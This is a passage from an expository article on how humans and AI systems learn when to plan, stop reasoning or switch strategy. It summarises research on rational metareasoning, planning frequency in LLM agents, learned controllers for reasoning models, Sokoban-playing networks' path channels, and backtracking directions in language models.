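score(s, f) = predicted utility(s, f) − c × predicted time(s, f)

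Here, s is a method, f is the list of features, and c is the value of a unit of time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* restates the model as a loop. For each problem, the person notes the features, picks one method from a fixed set, and finds out how good the result was and how long the method took. This feedback improves the predictions for the next problem.

In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Hamrick and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth along the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, so it is quick when the list is almost sorted. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and combines them into longer ones, and its speed depends much less on the starting order.

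In an invented example, practice has taught someone that cocktail sort takes 10 seconds plus 2 for every pair of numbers in the wrong order, while merge sort takes 5 seconds per number. For eight numbers with three pairs in the wrong order, she predicts 16 seconds for cocktail sort and 40 for merge sort. If the eight numbers are in reverse order, all 28 pairs are wrong, and she predicts 66 seconds for cocktail sort and still 40 for merge sort. She can choose well for a list she has never seen because she has learned how each method's time depends on features of the list.

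The participants quickly learned to choose this way. They tended to use merge sort for long lists in nearly reverse order and cocktail sort for short lists that were nearly sorted. This fits the model but not the earlier theories of strategy choice tested against it. For example, someone who tracked only each method's average success would gradually settle on one method for every list.

The model treats each problem as a separate episode in which the chosen method runs to completion, so it explains how people come to start with a suitable method but not why they abandon one halfway. One could extend it by adding "twenty minutes without progress" as a feature and letting the person choose again. The AI systems below do something closer to this.

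### Rewarding only the reasoning that helps

Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016), an early design for neural networks, penalized extra steps during training, so the network learned how many to take on each input. At each step the network produced a number, and it stopped when the numbers added up to nearly one.

With language models, the thinking is usually a written chain of reasoning, and the charge is for its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, score a chain like this:

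reward(z) = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, z is the chain and γ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model would answer correctly with probability 0.2 without reasoning. A chain of 50 tokens that raises this probability to 0.8 scores log 4 − 0.5, or about 0.89. A chain of 150 tokens that raises it to 0.9 scores almost zero. The longer chain makes the model more reliable, but the extra 100 tokens lower the score by more than the added reliability raises it.

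In each round of training, the model writes four chains for every question. The researchers keep the chains that score above the average for their question and fine-tune the model on them. After five rounds, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote an average of 146 tokens per question. A model trained with a standard method, which keeps every chain that leads to a correct answer, whatever its length, wrote 215 tokens. The first model was 63.5% accurate and the second 61.9%, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which was more accurate.

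A model could achieve this by reasoning less about everything, so the researchers separated the questions the original model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. All the methods produced shorter chains for the easy questions than for the hard ones, but the researchers' method widened the gap. In one model, chains for easy questions were about half as long as those for hard ones.

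The reward is close to a direct calculation of a chain's value, but it requires the correct answer y. That answer isn't available for a new question, so the calculation can only happen during training. Training leaves the model with a tendency to write more before answering some questions than others. The model stops reasoning by starting its answer, which it chooses to do in the same way it chooses any other token.

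### Learning when to plan

An agent that acts over hundreds of steps has to decide repeatedly whether its plan is still good enough. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to make this decision in Crafter, a survival game on a grid. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures, and earns rewards for reaching any of 22 achievements. At each step, it reads a description of its surroundings and writes either an action alone or a plan followed by an action. Each plan stays in the agent's input until the agent writes a new one.

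The researchers define the benefit of writing a new plan, the planning advantage, as

A_plan(c) = E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)]

where c is the agent's current observation and recent history, p is its current plan, and p′ is a new plan. V is the future reward it can expect under a plan, and E averages over the new plans it might write. Planning is worthwhile when this advantage is greater than

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

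C_tokens grows with the length of the plan. C_latency is the loss from delay, which is zero in Crafter because the game waits for the agent. C_noise is the harm from changing course too often. The researchers model it as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans. This loss is zero if the plans are perfect (Q = 1). If Q is 0.5, an agent that plans at every step loses 0.5k, and one that plans every fourth step loses 0.125k.

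A single network decides whether to plan, writes the plan and picks the action. It decides to plan by starting its output with the token that opens a plan, without computing any of these quantities. The formulas describe what training ought to favour. If planning at certain moments leads to more reward, reinforcement learning should make the opening token more likely at those moments.

The results below are normalized scores for the game Crafter. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and received only instructions, while the smaller one has 8 billion and received further training.

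| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, instructions only | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Larger model, instructions only | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Larger model, instructions only | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Smaller model, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Smaller model, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
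| Smaller model, demonstrations then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Smaller model, demonstrations then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and lost most of the benefit. The researchers saw a likely reason in a second test, where an agent had to navigate a network of points while seeing only the nearby ones. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. An agent that never planned also backtracked a great deal, so planning made behaviour steadier as long as the agent kept to each plan for a while.

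The best planning frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best on that second test when it planned once at the start or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues found that models told to plan only when necessary often ended up always planning or never planning.

They therefore first had the larger model play 1,024 games, and trained the smaller one to imitate them. In each game, the larger model planned at a fixed interval, which the researchers chose at random between 2 and 12 steps. These demonstrations showed what plans look like and how to follow them, but not when to plan, because the interval did not depend on what was happening in the game. Any skill at timing had to come from the reinforcement learning that followed.

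With reinforcement learning but no demonstrations, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, worse than the 0.274 of the agent that never planned. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already shows, and this model had no useful planning to strengthen. When trained on demonstrations first, the agent scored 0.387, slightly more than the 0.379 of a model almost nine times its size, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is more impressive than the small lead in score.

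In early runs, the researchers penalized frequent planning and long outputs, but the agents often stopped planning, so the researchers removed the penalties. The agents' plans still became rarer and shorter during training, presumably because needless replanning lowered their scores. In a separate test with a penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 per planning token, agents planned less and their scores hardly changed.

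Paglieri and colleagues suggest that well-trained agents start to plan internally, without writing the plan down. The written plans may also not have been contributing much by then. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but if the first is correct, counting written plans would underestimate how much the agent was planning.

Its timing did improve. Another language model judged whether the agent finished each plan within 15 steps or had a good reason to replace it, such as a new threat or low health. After imitation alone, the agent finished 16% of its plans and replaced 35% for a good reason. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 20% and 41%. In one game, the agent interrupted what it was doing to look for food because its supply was low. About two plans in five were still neither finished in time nor replaced for a reason the judge accepted.

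### A switch learned by imitation

Researchers have tried for years to train agents that choose among multi-step routines, such as "go to the door", and learn when each routine should end. The best-known design, the option-critic (Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, 2017), learns the routines and their stopping conditions together from reward. According to *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), such methods tend to fail in practice because the routines degenerate.

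One system learns when to switch before it receives any reward. It starts with a base model trained to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. Each expert visits coloured cells in a particular order, either as a point moving on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot that controls its eight joints. The recordings don't state which cell the expert is heading for, but linear probes could partly recover this subgoal from the base model's activations, with increasing confidence as the expert's movements made it clearer.

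The researchers then freeze the base model, so that its weights no longer change, and attach a second network called the metacontroller. This network alters the activations h halfway through the base model:

h ← h + U × h

U is a matrix, and different matrices send the base model towards different cells. Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same amount every time, the change here depends on the activations themselves. The metacontroller produces U from a short list of numbers z, which acts as a code for the present subgoal. At each step it proposes a new code z′ and combines it with the old one:

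z(t) = β(t) × z′(t) + [1 − β(t)] × z(t − 1)

The metacontroller computes the gate β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current activations, a summary of past activations and the current code. At 0 the current code stays, and at 1 the new code replaces it. Values in between would blend the two codes.

Training minimizes this loss, added up over all the steps of the recordings:

loss = −ln P(a(t) | o(1 … t), z(1 … t)) + α × KL(t)

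The first term is large when the combined system gives a low probability to the expert's action a(t), given the observations o and the codes so far. KL(t) measures how far the distribution of proposed codes departs from a fixed bell curve, and so how much information the proposal can carry. The constant α sets how heavily the loss penalises that information. The loss includes no reward for reaching a coloured cell.

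This should produce a switch because the loss penalizes proposals that depart from the bell curve. During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including what the expert does later, so it could in principle pass the base model a new hint at every step. The penalty discourages this. While the gate is at 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can stay at the bell curve and add nothing to the loss. It has to carry information only when the gate opens.

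For example, a run might have 300 steps and three subgoals, each one of four colours. Identifying a colour takes about 1.4 nats of information, so sending it once per subgoal takes about 4.2 nats, while sending it at every step takes about 416. The way to predict the expert with the least information is therefore to send a code when the subgoal changes and keep it until the next change.

The metacontroller learned to open its gate when the expert in the recordings moved on to a new subgoal, and to keep it almost completely shut in between. The loss had no term that favoured rare or all-or-nothing switching.

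The codes were less precise than the timing, and they influenced where the robot went without fully determining it. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" partway through a run, the robot reached the blue cell 36% of the time, compared with 23% without it. When they tried to send the robot directly from one particular cell to another, a move that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%.

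The result depended on freezing the base model. When the researchers trained both networks together on the same loss, the gate usually opened once at the beginning and never again. Presumably, a base model that is still being trained can learn to carry out a whole route from one early message, so later switches become unnecessary. When Paglieri and colleagues weakened the penalty for departing from their starting model, their agent similarly tended to plan once at the start of the game and then stop planning.

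Only at the next stage did the researchers introduce reward, giving a single reward for completing a whole route. These routes were longer and in new orders, on a grid with twelve colours instead of the six used for the practice routes. A new network, which sees only the past, learns by reinforcement to propose the codes. The gate now rounds to fully open or fully shut, and its weights stay fixed, so the agent learns from reward where to go next but not when to choose again.

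Kobayashi and colleagues report a high success rate for this method. Standard reinforcement learning on the base model failed because the model initially had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing a route, so it almost never received a reward to learn from. Three alternatives also failed to learn within a million attempts: an earlier method that also finds routines in recordings, a metacontroller trained together with its base model, and a metacontroller whose gate was always open. The open-gate version succeeded fairly often at first but couldn't build on its successes. It chose a new code at every step, so the credit for one reward had to be divided among many more decisions.

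These tasks are small and artificial. The experts in the metacontroller's recordings were close to optimal and rarely turned back, so the gate was trained mostly on examples of agents moving on because they had reached a cell. An agent trained this way may be able to detect when a step is complete but not when it has become hopeless. To learn the latter by imitation, it would need recordings of experts who give up at sensible moments.

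### A second model that watches the first

A reasoning model can find the right answer and then go on checking it for thousands of tokens, sometimes until it talks itself out of it. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, deal with this by leaving the reasoning model frozen and training a smaller language model to supervise it. At the end of a paragraph, the reasoner pauses and the controller chooses one of four actions:

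- Continue, which adds nothing.
- Shorten, which adds a sentence asking for only the essential steps.
- Skip, which asks the reasoner to move to the answer with as little further reasoning as possible.
- Stop, which says that the reasoning is sufficient and asks for the conclusion.

The controller outputs only the name of an action, with no hints about the solution. It can stop the reasoner or reduce the resources it uses, but it can't switch the reasoner to a different method, so it covers only some changes in strategy.

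Its training signal depends only on how the whole run turns out. The system attempts each practice problem eight times. A wrong answer earns −1, whatever its length. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, which depends on its length L compared with the longest and shortest correct attempts:

bonus = 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

Training then makes the controller's choices more likely in attempts that scored above the group's average and less likely in those that scored below it. For simplicity, suppose a group has four attempts, of which three are correct, at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and one is wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, with an average of about 0.69, so training encourages even the longest correct attempt. If the fourth attempt were also correct and took 4,000 tokens, the average would be about 1.19, and training would discourage both 4,000-token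 attempts. Training therefore discourages long correct attempts only when most attempts in the group are correct.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter controller on 7,500 mathematical problems and paired it with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner. Across the four benchmarks in their main comparison, average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0% and the number of tokens fell by 47.3%, including the controller's own output. (Their overall summary gives slightly different averages, with accuracy up 4.7 points and tokens down 53.3%.) The largest gain in accuracy, from 32.8% to 42.4%, was on a set of difficult science questions. The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on a mathematics competition comes from two more correct answers out of 30.

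The same controller also worked with reasoners it hadn't met in training. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% and token use fell by 53.7%. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, token use fell by 45.6% and accuracy stayed about the same. The controller evidently learned some signs of wasted reasoning that different models share.

Training mostly taught the controller to interfere less. On the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, the untrained controller chose "continue" 0.6% of the time and "shorten" 86.9%. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2% of the time and "shorten" 7.6%. The trained controller also adjusted to difficulty, choosing "stop" in 15% of its decisions on the easiest problems and 5% on the hardest.

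Wen and colleagues tested five larger, general-purpose models as the controller, without training them for the job. The small trained controller achieved higher accuracy than every one of them on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna saved more tokens than the small controller, but it reduced the reasoner's accuracy on one mathematics test from 73.5% to 53.0%. A model can be good at mathematics and still stop another model's proof too early, much as Schoenfeld's observations of human problem solvers suggest.

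Two further tests show how much the designers' choices matter. The first changed when the controller intervenes. Intervening at transition words made the reasoning much shorter but sharply reduced accuracy on most benchmarks, while intervening every 300 tokens made the reasoning longer than it was with no controller. The second test doubled the maximum bonus for short answers, which reduced accuracy on the mathematics competition from 56.7% to 30.7%, well below the 50.0% that the reasoner achieved alone. A controller trained to put too much weight on saving thinking gives up too soon, for the same reason as an agent that uses the wrong weight in its calculations.

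### What remains after training

A learned controller can still compare values when it runs. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that first chooses a destination and then plans a path there. Its meta-controller decides when to switch from choosing a destination to planning the path by comparing the expected reward of the current destination with that of the next best one. Svegliato and colleagues' stop-or-continue controller likewise compares two learned estimates each time it checks whether to stop.

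The three AI systems described above have no such explicit step. Paglieri and colleagues did use a separate billion-parameter network to estimate future reward and guide training, but the finished agent plays without it. A learned controller might still represent something like an estimate of value in its activations, so the absence of an explicit step doesn't establish how it decides or whether it is an optimizer.

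If the price of computing rose tenfold overnight, an agent that calculates the value of each computation could use the new price in its next decision. These three controllers would keep switching as before unless someone retrained them or the change showed up in their inputs. Wen and colleagues compared their controller with one that does receive such a signal, the number of tokens it has left. A user can adjust that controller without retraining it but has to guess the right budget for each problem. With the budgets Wen and colleagues chose, it saved fewer tokens and was less accurate on average than their own controller.

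| System | Where the switch sits | What trained it | Does it estimate value at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues | In the agent's own output, as the choice to begin with a plan | Imitation of games with plans at fixed intervals, then reinforcement learning on the game's rewards | Not explicitly; a separate network did so during training |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | In a gate inside a second network, which alters the activations of a frozen model | Predicting experts' actions, with a charge for information and no task reward | Not explicitly; the gate responds to activations and the current code |
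| Wen and colleagues | In a second language model, which picks one of four instructions for a frozen reasoner | Reinforcement learning on correct answers, with a bonus for short ones | Not explicitly; it reads the reasoning and names an action |

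## A traced case: a network that plays Sokoban

An observer can time when a learned controller switches strategy but can't see what inside it causes the switch. Researchers have traced a change of plan to the weights responsible in one small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor, with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The level ends when every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again. If that corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved.

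Other fatal moves look like progress. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels where a corridor has one target at its entrance and a box and a second target at its far end. The player starts beside another box and can push it onto the nearer target in one move, but that push seals the corridor.

Programs for such puzzles usually contain a model of the rules and a search routine. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a network with neither, to test whether reinforcement learning alone could produce planning. The network takes in the board and outputs a move and an estimate of future reward. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps its activations from one tick to the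 next, so it can continue an earlier computation.

Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers using small sets of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. A square's new numbers depend on the old ones at that square and its eight neighbours, so information mostly spreads one square at a time.

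In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off and 0.1 for every step. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

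### A plan that researchers can alter

The researchers used linear probes to look for a plan in the activations. The most successful probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would give a different direction. On difficult levels, the box went the new way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were attempts to make the agent ruin the level, which it tended to resist. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure was 82.5%. The network therefore uses the information that the probe reads. After the researchers stopped pushing it towards a poor plan, it usually formed and followed a better one.

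### Pacing

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. It loses 0.1 per step, but Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that it paces to gain computing time before it makes a move it can't undo. The game has no "think" action, but every step gives the network three more ticks.

Pacing for six steps loses 0.6 points, while finishing a level earns 10. Leaving out the other rewards, the pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable keeps losing 0.1 points per step until time runs out.

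If this explanation is right, the plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve quickly during it. To check, the researchers compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other games. They scored the plan by F1, which reaches 100% only if a prediction has no false alarms and no omissions. The plan scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the matching steps. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, 60% faster than the 0.60 points per step outside them.

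That comparison can't rule out a coincidence, since plans might improve fastest in the levels where the agent happens to wander. The researchers therefore retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, and in some versions penalized it less than moving. An agent that walks only to delay its next push should stand still instead, while one that walks in circles by mistake has no reason to stop, even when standing still carries the smaller penalty.

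As the penalty for standing still fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the agents stood still more and walked in circles less. The total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same or fell slightly. So the agents had been walking in circles to delay, which they had no other way to do. Some circling remained, and the researchers think a small part of it is accidental.

An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule would think more if thinking lost it fewer points. But a saving of 0.05 points per step is tiny beside the 10 points for finishing, so the best amount of thinking may hardly have changed.

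The researchers could also give the network this time by showing it the same board repeatedly before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. They also raised the success rate on the harder levels by 4.7%, close to the gain of about 5% that Guez and colleagues had found. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it had previously put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly.

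Training produced the meta-level decision to pace, but the network seems to have no clear record of making it. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes".

### The missing score

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the network works like a textbook planner, which generates several plans, scores each one and follows the best. They could read the network's estimate of its total future reward from the activations almost perfectly, but this was a single number for the whole situation. They found no separate score for each plan, no sign that the network held several plans at once, and no mechanism for comparing them. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might score plans in a form their probes could not detect.

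### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan directly from the network's channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026). Of the 96 channels, 59 hold future moves, and the researchers call these path channels. In a channel for downward pushes, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

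To test these labels, the researchers erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute what it could from the board. This removes a stored plan but leaves short-term calculations intact.

| Channels whose memory the researchers erased | Fall in the success rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
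| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row allows a comparison between equal numbers of channels, which matters because erasing more channels would probably do more harm whatever they held. With equal numbers, erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing other channels.

The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by placing positive numbers on nearby squares.
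2. Extension kernels copy a positive number to the next square in line. They work forwards from a box, and backwards from a target to the squares a box could come from.
3. Other kernels turn the route by copying the number into the channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension.
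5. When the short-term channels for two directions are active at the same square, each reduces the other. The stronger one soon silences its rival.

The researchers demonstrated the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one down then right, the other right then down. Both appeared in the channels at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold alternative routes at the same time, which the 2024 study had not detected.

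### A dead end, step by step

The same parts can also let the network abandon a route. The researchers show this on a 20-by-20 level with three marked squares, D1, D2 and D3. The route grows backwards from the target, so the channel for downward pushes fills from the bottom up.

At D1, the growing route can continue up or turn left. Both directions receive some activation, but going up receives much more and suppresses the turn. The route climbs to D2, meets a wall, turns, and runs into another wall at D3. This second wall produces a strong negative number, which the extension kernels copy back along the route towards D2, as they would any other number. The negative number cancels the positive numbers that marked the failed stretch. The upward route then weakens at D1, which lets the left turn grow and join the part of the route that has been growing forwards from the box. The route had hit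 the wall by the agent's fifth step, and the network had found the correct route by the ninth.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anything comparing whole routes. Suppose a route runs from a junction through two more squares to a wall. At each tick, each square's number becomes the average of itself and the number on the next square towards the wall, while the wall's number stays at −3.

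| Tick | Junction | Second square | Third square | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |

If a rival route has a strength of 0.6 at the junction, it takes over at tick 3. The wall affects the junction only through a number that the junction's neighbours pass along.

To confirm the cause, the researchers made the negative numbers around D3 positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute this difference to negative numbers in short-term channels also having other functions, such as suppressing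 rival directions.

The same kernels that extend a promising route also erase a failed one, and no separate part of the network handles giving up. The strength of these kernels affects how long the network keeps pursuing a route. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve versions of the level up to 40 by 40. But when the weights were multiplied by 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

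### What makes a route win

The strongest route is usually the shortest, but the network does not seem to measure length. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one tends to connect first and suppress the others. The researchers separated length from speed by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was missing two squares, the longer one won because it arrived with higher activation. When the longer one was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the shorter one won.

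The training reward penalizes every step, so the 7-square route was the better choice both times. In ordinary play, the network's preference for short routes is a side effect of how it builds them. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the activations to estimates of how good each move is, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network picks the strongest option. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call this "sort of a value function". They also call the network a learned optimizer, a label whose accuracy depends on whether such activations count as scores.

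### Bush and colleagues' reading

Bush and colleagues trained their own network of the same design and concluded that it searches. They call the search parallel because the network extends several routes at once, and bidirectional because it works from both boxes and targets. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. As evidence that the network evaluates its plans, they show that it revises ones that would fail. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. In others, it assigned two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the network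 found a way around it.

Removing a wall had a less reliable effect. In three of the five examples shown, the network switched to the shorter route that had opened up. In the other two it kept the old route, which still worked, much as Ashby's homeostat keeps a setting that works. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished.

They also found that longer corridors required more thinking. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the agent building its route a few squares at a time.

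Both groups find a plan that grows from both ends, improves with computing time, changes when a route fails, and controls what the agent does. Bush and colleagues infer from the way plans change that the network evaluates them, but the process would meet the 2024 study's criterion for search only if the network generated several plans and chose the one with the highest value. The mechanism found later partly fits each description. Rival routes compete, but through numbers at individual squares, and the worse route can win.

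### How far the result extends

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, and most of these networks also showed clear competition between directions. This means the mechanism is not an accident of one training run, although all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

Even in this network, much remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and returns to the first, and the researchers don't yet know how or when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. The traced mechanism explains how the agent changes route, but not what makes it start or stop pacing.

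Sokoban also suits this mechanism unusually well. The channels match the board square by square, so when a route fails, a negative number can start at a specific square and spread along a line of neighbouring squares. A failed proof has no such layout, and a language model that abandons one in its written reasoning may do so quite differently.

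## How language models switch lines of reasoning

A single word often marks a switch in a language model's reasoning. A reasoning model working on a proof may write "Wait" and go back over a step, or write "Alternatively" and start on another method. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which QwQ-32B-Preview changed course 24 times on one competition problem. Its first line of reasoning took 411 tokens and would have led to the answer if the model had followed it through. Instead, the model generated about 7,270 more tokens trying other approaches and ended with a guess.

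Something in the model's activations must make such a word likely. Most reasoning models start as base models, which have only learned to predict text. They then learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's solutions. Comparing a base model with the reasoning model made from it can show what the later training added.

### What training adds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. They worked in three steps:

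1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds, using the activations behind each sentence. They were looking for operations such as checking a result, setting a subgoal and backtracking. A sparse autoencoder did the sorting. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each set of activations from a few patterns out of a limited stock.
2. For each kind, they fitted a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning.
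3. They ran both models together on new problems. Where the two would write the same next token, the base model simply writes it. Where they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active kind, and the matching vector steers the base model.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model produces the text and the reasoning model determines the timing. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed. On one mathematics test, a base model scored 61.1%, its reasoning version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, so it closed 20.7 of the 34.7 percentage points, or about 60%.

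Averaged over three mathematics tests, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models trained on another model's demonstrations. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that all started from the same 32-billion-parameter base:

| How the reasoning model was trained | Average share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
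| Reinforcement learning only | 68% |
| Another model's demonstrations | 20% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations that its base model can already perform. Training on demonstrations also changes the operations themselves, because the demonstrations come from a different model, whose ways of reasoning the base model may lack. On this reading, a model trained only by reinforcement learning could already backtrack before that training, and learned when to do so. That fits Paglieri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning improved an agent's planning only after demonstrations had shown it how to plan. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for the other models may be low because their method failed to find good vectors for those models.

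Timing seems to matter in the hybrids. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. Applying a randomly chosen kind of reasoning at the right moments recovered only 20% to 28%. With steering at random moments, the smaller hybrid did worse than its base model and the larger one recovered 28%. The hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, which gives the vectors little opportunity to supply answers.

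However, the hybrid needs the finished reasoning model running beside it to signal when to act. The experiment indicates that much of what reinforcement learning added is the timing, but it doesn't explain the rule behind that timing. The 76% also covers every kind of reasoning the autoencoder found, not just switching.

### An old direction with a new use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied only backtracking. They used one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, trained on another model's demonstrations, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They passed the same written reasoning through both models and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the text in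 general to get a steering vector.

The vectors from the base model and the reasoning model pointed in similar directions, and they were about equally effective at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represents something that tends to precede a backtrack, and later training connected it to backtracking. The vector does not work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait", which suggests it represents something more abstract, though nobody has established what.

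This is one of the pairs for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered nothing. The two results are consistent, because steering the base model can't supply the missing behaviour if the model has the direction but no connection from it to backtracking. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes related work in which training on demonstrations produced many new attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens), while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

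Ward and colleagues found only part of the mechanism that makes the model backtrack. The direction they identified is active through much of the model's ordinary reasoning, sometimes without a backtrack following, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. They suspect that several such signals combine to trigger a switch.

### Confidence and backtracking

The model's confidence in its current answer may be one such signal. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the moments when a model has just proposed an answer and could either stop or go on. It covers three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

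The models proposed an answer about eight times per run on average, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. More than half the time, the next word after a proposal before the last was "Wait", "But" or something similar. Most of these apparent changes of course therefore led back to the same answer. Some may have been sensible checks by a second method, which a count of distinct answers would not show. Hu and colleagues' survey likewise describes reflection as mostly confirming a model's existing conclusion, although training on examples that contain reflection makes first attempts more accurate.

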